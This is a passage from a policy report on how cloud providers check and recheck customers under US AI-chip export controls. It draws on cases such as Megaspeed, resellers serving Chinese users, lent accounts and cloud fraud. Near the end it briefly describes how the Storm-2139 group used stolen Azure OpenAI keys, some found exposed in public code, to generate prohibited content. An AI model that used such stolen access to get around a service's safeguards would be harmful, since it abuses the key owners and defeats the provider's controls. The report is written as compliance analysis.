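Congress may give BIS a firmer legal basis. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. The bill passed partly because many people see a gap in BIS's current powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS worked around the gap in November by attaching its new condition to the supply of chips.

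Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring the Senate version, S. 3519. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming laws.

The Act would not itself set a schedule for rechecking customers. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that implementing it would require KYC-style checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies to prepare to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions. BIS would have to decide how often to repeat the checks, which it did not do in the 2024 draft.

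The Act would make the biggest change for data centres inside the United States. At present, Tarnholt's provider could move the company's work from Sweden to Virginia and keep supplying all 1,024 chips without a licence under section 744.24. The Act would let BIS require a licence there too.

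## Changes of ownership: Megaspeed and companies re-registered abroad

Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, a provider may need a licence because of where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a single sale of shares can create or remove that requirement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips and rents out their computing power, separated from a Chinese gaming group in 2023. Authorities in the United States and Singapore are still investigating it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that another company, based in China, had kept the same owners but set up a Malaysian company to rent computing power.

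### Megaspeed's separation and its purchases

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had belonged to 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, until the two split in 2023. In November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in third countries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. Suppliers would have needed a licence to sell those chips to a subsidiary of 7Road, but not to an independent company in Singapore. The timing does not show why the companies separated.

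Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed's contracts and other transactions from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). The total includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals, so it is much larger than the company's actual sales or purchases. The six largest hardware orders add up to about $2.5 billion. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, bought much of its equipment from Aivres Systems, a Californian supplier with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the US blacklist.

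One of Megaspeed's main customers was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. A $1.1 billion agreement listed among the Alibaba deals added 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity, due by 28 February 2026. (A petaflop here means 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.) In July 2025 Speedmatrix had ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 chips. That order was probably meant for this agreement, because 44,820 petaflops divided by 249 is exactly 180 petaflops, the 16-bit speed of a standard rack of 72 GB300s.

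That capacity has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 717 million, about 60 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. However, when the companies made the agreement, renting chips in South-east Asia to a Chinese-owned company did not generally require a US licence. Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead, who used all the equipment or whether the companies obtained any export licences they needed.

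### What the authorities have found

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Megaspeed is suspected of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China, but neither department has announced a finding that it did.

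On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without proving that any chips were diverted.

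A provider relying on searches of the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed until at least 22 months after the US investigation began. BIS recorded "7Road International" as an alias, so a search for a customer's former names would now also find a match.

Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025. Companies had exported the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere. The clearest official statement on who controlled Megaspeed comes from the country's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*. It describes Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, as the company's chief executive and chairperson at the time and "one of the key controllers".

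In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues. The police could not get an accurate answer about who ran the company even while they held Huang's passport, so a cloud provider would probably not have got one from an ownership form.

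Megaspeed denies breaking export rules. It says Huang left on 30 August 2025 and has had no role since, and that it has hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

A new chief executive is a good reason to re-screen a customer, but the provider should keep the former chief executive's name on file. If a provider had replaced Huang's name with her successor's in September 2025, later searches for her would not have returned Megaspeed.

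### Nvidia's replies

In October 2025 Nvidia told reporters that Megaspeed ran a small commercial cloud, had no shareholders in China, and was owned and operated entirely outside the country. Nvidia also said it had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. The claim about shareholders does not necessarily contradict the Singapore ministry's statement about Huang, because a person can control a company without owning shares in it. Nvidia's description of the cloud as small is harder to reconcile with the records that Reuters saw, which include a contract for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity.

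Nvidia also says that it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts and replacements that the Commerce Department later allowed. But Bloomberg found Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). The same month, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no, which seems inconsistent with having banned Megaspeed in June.

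The November imports may well have been the chips ordered in July. If each of the 249 modules was a rack of 72 chips, Speedmatrix ordered 17,928 chips for $804 million, or about $44,850 each. The chips in the trade records cost almost exactly the same. If they were the same chips, Megaspeed placed the order a month after Nvidia's ban and received most of them four months later. Nvidia may have stopped its own sales while Megaspeed kept buying Nvidia chips inside other companies' servers.

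Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg found it was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also named eight data-centre operators it had visited, but two told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. A cloud provider could make the same mistake by closing a customer's account without telling its resellers.

### The company that became Malaysian

In March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their suitcases, according to the Wall Street Journal. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, which the company had rented in a Malaysian data centre. The engineers planned to take the trained model home.

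The company had rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its suppliers began to audit customers there more strictly, the Malaysian data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity instead. The company registered one with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

This customer could easily have passed a new sign-up check, because the Malaysian company and its directors were real. Malaysian law requires a private company to have at least one director who lives mainly in the country, so local directors are not suspicious in themselves. A better check would compare the new customer with the one it replaced. If the same engineers use the same servers and the same bank account pays for them, the provider should treat the new company as the old customer until it has evidence of a real sale.

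According to the Journal, the data centre in this case suggested the new company itself, so it knew who the customer was and did not need a better check. Only an outsider, such as Nvidia, a server supplier or an independent auditor, had a reason to look for the connection.

The arrangement may have been legal at the time. If each server held eight H100s, the servers had a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 38 million, so the same rental would now need a licence.

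### Three tests of ownership

A provider can ask which people own a customer, whether companies on a restricted list own it, or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

The first test is usually whether anyone owns at least 25 percent of the company, as in the US bank rules and the 2024 draft rule for cloud providers. The provider calculates a person's indirect share by multiplying the ownership percentages along the chain of companies.

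The second test comes from BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed companies together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. A company that reaches 50 percent counts as listed itself, so BIS counts its full stake in the next company down instead of multiplying the percentages.

The rule remains suspended until 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the latest extension to the truce between the United States and China. During the suspension, a listing does not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries, so BIS had to name each of the Megaspeed companies it wanted to restrict. A similar 50 percent test that the US Treasury applies to its own sanctions list remains in force.

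The chip controls use the third test and also depend on where the customer itself is headquartered. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied.

Tarnholt, the invented Danish customer, shows how far the answers can differ. In this example, the Shenzhen group behind it is on the Entity List, and the group's chairman owns 40 percent of the group. In August 2025 the group's Luxembourg holding company buys 70 percent of Tarnholt. The group later sells 40 percent of the holding company to a Singapore investment fund with many small investors, and then another 11 percent.

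| Test | Before the August 2025 sale | Group owns 100% of the holding company | Group owns 60% | Group owns 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with at least 25% of Tarnholt | Two founders, 50% each | Chairman, 28% | None (chairman has 16.8%) | None (chairman has 13.7%) |
| Affiliates Rule, if in force | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | No parent; Tarnholt is in Denmark | China | China | Singapore, if the fund takes control |

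When the group owns 60 percent of the holding company, its indirect share of Tarnholt is only 42 percent (60 percent of 70 percent). The Affiliates Rule still covers Tarnholt, because the holding company counts as listed and owns 70 percent of it. The next sale, of just 11 percent of a company in Luxembourg, changes the result of both of the last two tests. Tarnholt's own shareholders do not change in these later sales, so the Danish company register would show nothing new.

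If another company on the Entity List bought the 11 percent, listed companies would together own 60 percent of the holding company again, and the Affiliates Rule would cover Tarnholt.

For the November 2026 rule, a provider has to use the headquarters test. It is also the best of the three tests for identifying a widely held Chinese company, which the 25 percent test can miss. But it checks for a parent company, so it can miss control by an individual. If a Hong Kong resident personally controlled a Singapore company with no parent, the company could still pass as Singaporean.

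A new subsidiary of Megaspeed would also pass the headquarters test, since Singapore is not under a US arms embargo. A provider that wanted to avoid listed companies would need the 50 percent test, even while BIS has suspended its rule. Running all three tests on the same ownership chart adds little work, because most of the work is in drawing the chart.

Whatever the tests show, the Shenzhen group's remaining 49 percent should still prompt questions about who is really in charge.

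### How a provider could learn of a sale

The easiest way for a provider to learn of a change of ownership is from the customer. Tarnholt's founders know that they have sold most of their company and could tell the provider the same day. But they might not hear about a later sale of shares in the Luxembourg company, and they have little reason to report a change that could make them lose their chips.

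A contract can give customers a reason to report a change of ownership. The provider could require a signed ownership chart every year, and notice before any sale that changes the ultimate parent or gives a new owner a 25 percent stake. It could also reserve the right to suspend access if the customer hides a sale. To do so, it would only have to show that the customer broke the contract, which is much easier than proving an export offence. The clause costs almost nothing once a lawyer has written it, but it doesn't help the provider discover a sale that nobody reports.

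The provider can check the customer's answers against company registers. Denmark publishes the names of shareholders with 5 percent or more, so the Luxembourg company's 70 percent stake would appear there. Luxembourg's business register lists the shareholders of a private limited company (an S.à r.l.) but generally not those of a public limited company (an S.A.), so if the Luxembourg company is an S.A., the provider may be unable to trace the ownership further. Most register entries also come from the companies themselves, so they can contain the same false information the customer gave the provider.

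Commercial databases save the provider from searching each register by hand and can send an alert when an entry changes. But they draw on many of the same registers, so a second database that copied its entry from the Danish register would not be independent confirmation.

Merger filings are useful mainly for large deals. The main EU test applies when the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. A start-up that spends $1.5 million a year on chips is far too small to meet that test. Denmark also screens some foreign investments in sensitive technology, but a cloud provider can't count on seeing the file. If the buyer is publicly traded, it may announce the deal before a filing becomes available.

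News reports can reveal deals that would not appear in any of these filings. SoftBank bought the US entity of SkyVault AI, a data-centre company led in part by a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Information's *How SoftBank Quietly Flipped a Megaspeed-Linked Data Center Firm*. A provider that read this would have to check which SkyVault company had signed its contract, because a sale of the US entity does not necessarily change the owner of the others.

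### Registers that providers can't search

The United States was building a national register of beneficial owners until March 2025, when FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the country. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to report, and they did not have to name American owners. If the Shenzhen group held the Luxembourg company through a Delaware company, a provider would not find the Delaware company's owners in the state's public records.

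The exemption affected cloud providers less than investigators, because providers had never had access to the register. Congress had not opened it to the public, though banks could use it with a customer's consent. For the register to help with re-verification, the government would have to restore the reporting duty and give cloud providers access.

The EU's top court ended general public access to registers of beneficial owners in November 2022 on privacy grounds. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", including someone who is likely to do business with a company and wants to avoid a link to money laundering. A cloud provider might qualify when a customer signs up. Its case would be weaker for repeated searches of existing customers, and weaker still if it was searching to comply with US export controls.

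Banks have a legal duty to check their customers' owners, so they can use the EU registers more freely than cloud providers can. Once the 28-day reporting duty applies to EU companies from July 2027, Tarnholt's bank could therefore learn of a sale from the register while its cloud provider does not. The provider could ask Tarnholt for a fresh extract from the register, but it should check with the registrar that the extract is genuine.

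### Nominees and control without shares

A nominee holds shares or a director's seat for someone else. None of the three tests detects a nominee who doesn't disclose this role, just as repeated checks don't detect any false identity accepted at sign-up. Better registers would help only if somebody forced nominees to identify themselves.

Since June 2025, Singapore has required companies to tell the registrar which of their directors and shareholders are nominees, and whom they act for. The public can see who is a nominee but not whom they act for, so a provider at least knows whom to question. Many nominees are appointed for innocent reasons, often because a foreign owner needs a local director, so refusing every customer that has one would drive away honest customers. A provider could reasonably refuse a large order from a customer that won't name the person behind its nominee. A nominee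 who lies to the registrar will still go undetected unless the provider traces where the customer's money comes from or checks who uses the chips.

Control without shares can be hard to judge even when it is open. A lender may be able to veto important decisions, an investor may hold an option to buy the company, and a family member may give orders without a formal role. A large customer can also gain influence by paying in advance. Megaspeed's records include two refundable deposits linked to Alibaba's subsidiary, of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion. If Apex paid them in full, they exceeded Megaspeed's six largest hardware orders combined. Customers often pay deposits to reserve scarce chips, so these deposits do not show that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed, but Megaspeed's dependence on them would not appear on a chart of shareholders.

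A provider could ask its largest customers for shareholder agreements and details of options, major loans and the source of any unusually large deposit. Ten hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour would cost $5,000, which is little compared with Tarnholt's bill of about $2 million a month for 1,024 chips. The same review would be absurd for a customer that rents a few chips. Even the full set of papers would not reveal a secret agreement, so a provider that still has serious doubts should refuse to add chips while it looks for better evidence.

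## Verified customers who pass compute on to others

A provider can know who owns a customer and still not know who uses the chips. In three well-documented cases, reporters found Chinese users at the end of a chain of contracts. Nobody has shown that any company in these chains lied about its own identity.

| Reported | Chain from supplier to user | Size |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Amazon Web Services (AWS) → Yunda Technology → Shenzhen University | About $28,000 |
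| 2025 | Nvidia → Aivres → Indosat → INF Tech | About 2,300 chips, bought for about $100 million |
| December 2025 | Datasection → an unnamed third party → Tencent | Contracts worth more than $1.2 billion |

### Chinese universities and Amazon's cloud

Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technology or cloud services within a year, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, which carries the Reuters report. Four of them named AWS as the provider and reached it through Chinese intermediaries.

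Shenzhen University went through Yunda Technology to get an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, and spent 200,000 yuan on it. At the October 2026 price, that amount would cover the rent of 14 H100s for a month. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but told Reuters it had not gone ahead.

A much larger tender came from an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, which wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. Those 4,000 chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20 million, well above the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule. A company in Hefei won the contract in April 2024, but Reuters could not find out which cloud provider, if any, the company was using. In May the US government put the university on the Entity List. A provider that rechecked its customers' names that day would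 have searched for the Hefei company and missed the university.

Renting the chips was legal at the time, and AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws. Two former executives said Amazon had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients, so the company knew it had Chinese customers, but that does not show it knew about Shenzhen University. Neither the university nor Yunda replied to Reuters.

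Reuters found these users without help from the intermediaries. A provider could run the same search for its own name in Chinese procurement databases, which might take an employee a few hours a month. The search would find only public bodies, and only while they keep naming their suppliers.

### INF Tech and Indosat

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Indonesia. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, the Californian server maker that also supplied Megaspeed. Aivres sold the racks to the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. Indosat rented the computing power to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health.

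Aivres is based in the United States, so it could still work with Nvidia even though the blacklisted server maker Inspur owns a third of its parent company, according to Fudzilla's *China taps Nvidia kit through a maze of middlemen*.

Fudzilla adds that Indosat bought the racks only after Aivres had lined up INF Tech as a customer. If so, both companies knew before the sale who would use the chips. Nvidia was three contracts away from INF Tech and would have learned nothing about it from repeated checks on Aivres.

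Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, and INF Tech was not on the Entity List, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The data-centre contractor Introl reports in *Remote Access Security Act* that INF Tech told the Journal it complied with US export controls and did no research with military applications. Critics reply that China's policy of merging civilian and military development makes the two hard to tell apart.

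The denial of military work mattered legally as well. BIS's May 2025 policy statement on AI for weapons and military intelligence also covered US persons who knowingly provided "any 'support'" for training such models for Chinese-headquartered parties. It would not normally have covered a model for reading medical records.

### Tencent and Datasection

Datasection is a Japanese company that sold marketing services before it moved into AI data centres. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Datasection had won more than $1.2 billion in contracts for a large part of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. The main customer was Tencent, the Chinese technology group, which dealt with the company through a third party, according to Wccftech's *China's Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*.

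Datasection kept ownership of the chips and rented out their computing power (Benzinga, 2025). This made a large legal difference because BIS treated genuine data-centre operators separately from suppliers sending chips to Chinese-owned companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

Datasection probably knew who it was serving. It had announced that the chips in Osaka and Sydney would serve "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers", according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. Its chief executive declined to name Tencent, citing confidentiality, according to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025). Nvidia replied that export rules were designed to let approved firms build and run clouds outside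 restricted countries, and that selling to those clouds served American interests.

Other Chinese companies rented on a similar scale. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was assembling more than $2.5 billion of Blackwell systems through Aolani Cloud, a Singapore provider.

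### Why a second identity check finds nothing

Suppose AWS had checked Yunda again every month. Each time it would have found the same Chinese company with the same owners. Aivres would have found the same Indonesian telecoms company, and Datasection the same third party. A perfect ownership chart would not help either, because the user does not own the account holder. (A user that secretly owned the account holder would be a case of disguised ownership, which better evidence about the owners could reveal.)

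The missing information was sometimes easy to get. Aivres and Indosat apparently had INF Tech's name from the start, and Datasection knew enough to describe its customer in public. But they had little legal reason to pass this information to their own suppliers. For openly run chains like these, a provider may learn more by requiring each company to name the next one than by investigating its direct customer more thoroughly.

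### Since the November 2026 rule

The US government was looking at these rentals before it restricted them. In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely, even though this remote use was legal, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both the Indosat and Datasection rentals are large enough to fall under the new rule, which also covers renting through a third party. Indosat's 32 racks have a TPP of about 92 million, assuming the standard 16-bit speed of 180 petaflops per rack. Datasection would pass the threshold if Tencent used 334 of the 15,000 chips, assuming each chip performs at the B200's rate. If INF Tech and Tencent are still renting, the operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, unless the exemption for recommender systems applies.

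Indosat also faces the new licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US. The requirement covers five countries, which do not include Japan or Australia, so Datasection has more freedom to import chips for other customers. Neither company appears to have announced a licence or an end to its contract by early December.

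The rule doesn't cover chips in American data centres, but if Shenzhen University's 14 chips were abroad, AWS would have to count them towards the total for that site and any linked sites. Fourteen H100s come to about 220,000 TPP, less than 2 percent of the threshold.

Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion abroad, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule. Depending on the countermeasures, providers outside both countries could face conflicting demands.

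### End-user declarations

In an end-user declaration, the account holder states who will actually use the chips. The January 2026 policy on chip exports to China offers a model, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a list of remote users that also covers users elsewhere if their ultimate parent is headquartered in China or one of seven other places.

A cloud provider could ask each reseller for the name and ultimate parent of every user, the number of chips each user gets, and whether that user may rent those chips to others. It could require a new declaration before a new user joins, and a fresh signature every quarter to catch changes the reseller forgot to report. With 50 users, one round of checks would cost about $1,950 at BIS's 2024 estimate of $39 per customer.

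Declarations would probably have worked well in the three cases, because the rentals were legal and the intermediaries had little to fear from naming the user. They will work less well now that an intermediary can lose its contract by answering truthfully. Tencent's intermediary might have refused to answer, citing confidentiality. But Datasection's suppliers would at least have learned from a refusal that they did not know the user, and they could have held back the chips.

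A signature also has limited legal value. Recent enforcement cases show that standard wording cannot outweigh other signs of a violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026). The law firm suggests that data centres adopt a "high probability" protocol, with fixed criteria for deciding when warning signs amount to knowledge. It admits that many of these judgments will be wrong. Even so, fixed criteria make it harder for sales staff to be more lenient with large customers than with small ones.

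### Duties passed down to resellers

The 2024 draft rule would have required foreign resellers to run their own customer identification programmes. A provider can impose much the same duty by contract, requiring the reseller to identify its customers, check them again when their owners change, and put the same requirements in its own contracts. Without that last requirement, a user could avoid the checks by renting from a second reseller supplied by the first.

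Data-centre operators have a legal reason to want such clauses. US export controls apply to a chip for its whole life, so an operator may be liable if its tenants' own tenants include restricted users, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025).

Resellers also have to report how many chips they pass on. Suppose 20 resellers rent from the same data centre and each passes 40 H100s to Chinese-owned companies. No reseller would find 40 chips remarkable, but the total is 800, which is over the threshold. The provider can calculate that total only if every reseller reports its own number, ideally before the chips go into use.

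Anthropic's terms for its AI model Claude are an example of how such a duty can work in practice. In 2024 Amazon resold access to Claude through its Bedrock service, and told Reuters that Bedrock customers had to accept Anthropic's ban on using the model in China. Yet Amazon's Chinese-language posts promoted the chance to try "world-class AI models" and named a Chinese gaming firm as a Claude user. After Reuters asked about the posts, Amazon removed several and added notes to dozens of others saying that some services were unavailable in its China regions.

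This does not prove that anyone broke the terms, because Anthropic at the time allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries to use Claude from supported countries, and the gaming firm may have used it that way. But the posts show why a provider should check how a reseller sells the service as well as what the reseller has signed.

Resellers can fairly object to handing over their customer lists, since the provider often competes with them and could approach those customers directly. An independent auditor could hold the names, check them against the lists of restricted users, and give the provider only the matches and the TPP totals. Small resellers would find the auditor's fee hardest to afford.

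Information also gets less reliable as it passes through more companies. If each reseller passes on accurate details nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of the details will be accurate after three resellers. A provider could limit the number of resellers in a chain, or ask to deal directly with any user above a certain size.

The contract should also say what happens when one user fails the check. Closing the reseller's account would cut off the other 49 users, so the provider needs the right to have that user removed first.

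### Limits on subletting

Some customers that pass on compute are not resellers by trade. Tarnholt, the invented Danish customer, rented a quarter of its 64 chips to another start-up because it had more than it needed. A total ban on subletting would have left those chips idle and cost Tarnholt up to $31,500 a month at the October 2026 price.

A provider could instead allow subletting with written consent for each new user. For 16 chips, consent might take a day and require only the other start-up's name, owners and purpose. For 1,000 chips, the provider would want to check the user as thoroughly as it checks direct customers.

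A ban or a consent rule gives the provider a simple ground for suspension once it finds a tenant the customer hasn't disclosed, but the provider still has to find that tenant by other means.

### Bills too large for the business

A provider can look for hidden users by comparing a customer's bill with the size of its business. After Tarnholt expands its order to 1,024 chips, it owes about $24 million a year. Danish companies file annual accounts that anyone can read. If Tarnholt's accounts show $3 million in the bank, that covers about six weeks of the bill, and the provider should ask where the rest of the money will come from.

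This check takes perhaps an hour and can happen before the provider delivers the chips. Many start-ups would fail it for innocent reasons, since investors often pay for computing long before a start-up has revenue. A signed investment agreement would clear most of them. For Tarnholt, the answer would lead to the Shenzhen group.

Of the three cases, the comparison would have worked best on Datasection. A supplier could easily have seen that a former marketing company did not need 15,000 Blackwell chips for itself. Datasection could have explained that it now ran a cloud, and the obvious next question would have been whose workloads it would run.

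The check would have been much weaker for Indosat, because a national telecoms company could plausibly use 2,300 chips itself or rent them to Indonesian firms. Large companies can pass on a lot of compute before their bills look strange. To detect this resale or sharing, a provider would need to see how the chips are used.

### Lent accounts and money mules

Some customers pass on compute without a contract. A student might lend a login to a friend, or take payment to open an account in their own name for someone else. These account holders have genuine passports and will cooperate with a new identity check, whereas the victim of a stolen account has good reason to complain.

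Nobody seems to have counted lent cloud accounts. The closest parallel with published figures is the "money mule", a person who lets criminals move money through their bank account, sometimes without understanding why. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, investigators identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters.

In the UK, 25 firms reported to the Financial Conduct Authority that they had dropped 194,084 customers as money mules between January 2022 and September 2023. That is about 9,200 a month, even though UK banks have to verify every customer. The figures cover only the mules that firms caught, so they don't show what share escape.

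The firms reported only 37 percent of these people to the National Fraud Database, which other banks can search. The other 122,000 or so could apply to another bank and pass its identity check, and that bank would find no warning about them in the database. Cloud providers would have the same problem if they closed lent accounts without telling one another. If they shared a list, people would need a way to challenge mistaken entries.

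A mule bank account can be useful for a single payment, but a borrowed cloud account is useful only while the work runs, and somebody has to pay for it throughout. This helps the provider, which has reason to ask about a bill paid from a stranger's card. New personal accounts rarely come with access to hundreds of chips, so lending is a bigger concern for cybercrime than for the 12 million TPP threshold.

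The law deters people who lend cloud accounts less than it deters money mules. In the UK, a mule who knowingly launders money can go to prison for up to 14 years, but lending a cloud login usually only breaks the provider's terms of service.

Many people also share accounts innocently, especially in university laboratories where one professor pays for everyone. If a provider suspended every account with several users, it would mostly punish researchers. It could instead let account holders add named users for free, each with their own login. Most laboratories would have no reason to refuse, and staff could concentrate on accounts still shared in secret.

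## Stolen and fraudulently opened cloud accounts

Unlike people who willingly lend out a cloud account, some people lose control of their name or account without knowing. Sign-up fraud means opening a new account under a false or stolen identity, while a takeover means getting into an honest customer's account. A second check has to look for different things in each case.

Several of the best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers compete to earn new coins by verifying transactions. Mining takes a lot of computing power, so miners have a strong reason to make someone else pay for it.

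### Ho Jun Jia, posing as a game developer

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean also known as Matthew Ho, forged US driving licences for users of a dark-web forum. In return, the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and card details of 70 people, according to The Star (2022). One was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's American Express account and opened an AWS account in Merrill's name. He also opened accounts at Google, and used the identities of a Texas resident and the founder of an Indian technology company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*.

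Ho obtained about $5.2 million of computing from AWS and $250,000 from Google. US prosecutors alleged that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by data volume. He reached that level of use by tricking the providers into giving his accounts extra privileges, more processing power and storage, and more time to pay. The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) reports that he posed as Merrill at least 40 times between November 2017 and January 2018.

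AWS is only known to have asked about payment. It kept supplying Ho after he failed to pay a $1.8 million bill, and suspended the account in January 2018 after repeatedly emailing "Merrill" for payment. Ho had set up an email account in Merrill's name, so AWS was probably writing to Ho. Merrill's finance staff had paid some of the bills without noticing the fraud, which would have made the account look more trustworthy. A phone call to Riot Games' main office could have exposed Ho in the first week.

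Ho kept mining until March 2018. Singapore police arrested him in September 2019, and US prosecutors unsealed a 14-count indictment the next month. He pleaded guilty in Singapore to 12 charges, some for drug offences, and in June 2022 a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. Merrill got his money back, but Ho had not repaid any of his victims.

### Charles Parks and the training company

Charles O. Parks III, of Omaha, Nebraska, took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers between January and August 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He opened accounts under various names, email addresses and corporate affiliations, including two companies of his own, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC.

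Prosecutors did not name the two providers, but the trade publication DCD concluded from the prosecutors' descriptions that they were probably AWS and Microsoft. Parks used $2.58 million of computing at the first and $969,731 at the second, according to The Register. He repeatedly asked the first provider for expensive machines with graphics chips and launched tens of thousands of them, according to the indictment quoted by Toulas.

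To get higher limits, Parks told one provider that he was building "a global online training company" that would serve 10,000 students at once. He had no such company or students. The providers raised his service levels and let him pay later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). When they asked him about "questionable data usage" and his growing unpaid balances, he deflected.

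Reddick writes in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that Parks had five accounts at one provider, and that he twice started using a new one within a day of a suspension for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The provider did not recognise him when he came back.

Police arrested Parks in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the scheme ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes.

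Neither scheme would have made money if the miner had paid for the computing. Parks mined about 27 cents of cryptocurrency for every dollar of computing. Ho sold 203 of his roughly 1,470 Ether for S$350,000. At that price, all of it would have been worth about US$1.8 million, a third of what the computing cost. A customer who openly mines at such a loss may not intend to pay. Since 2022, Microsoft has required customers to get explicit approval before they mine on its Azure cloud.

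### Storm-2139 and the resale of stolen access

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that it accuses of stealing access to AI services and selling it. In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited content, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025). The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. A key is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request, and it is the default login for most Azure services. Anyone who has a key can use it until someone cancels it.

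The keys belonged to several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft could not establish how the group had obtained all of them. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says members collected login details that customers had exposed in public sources. A programmer can expose a key by forgetting to remove it from code before publishing the code.

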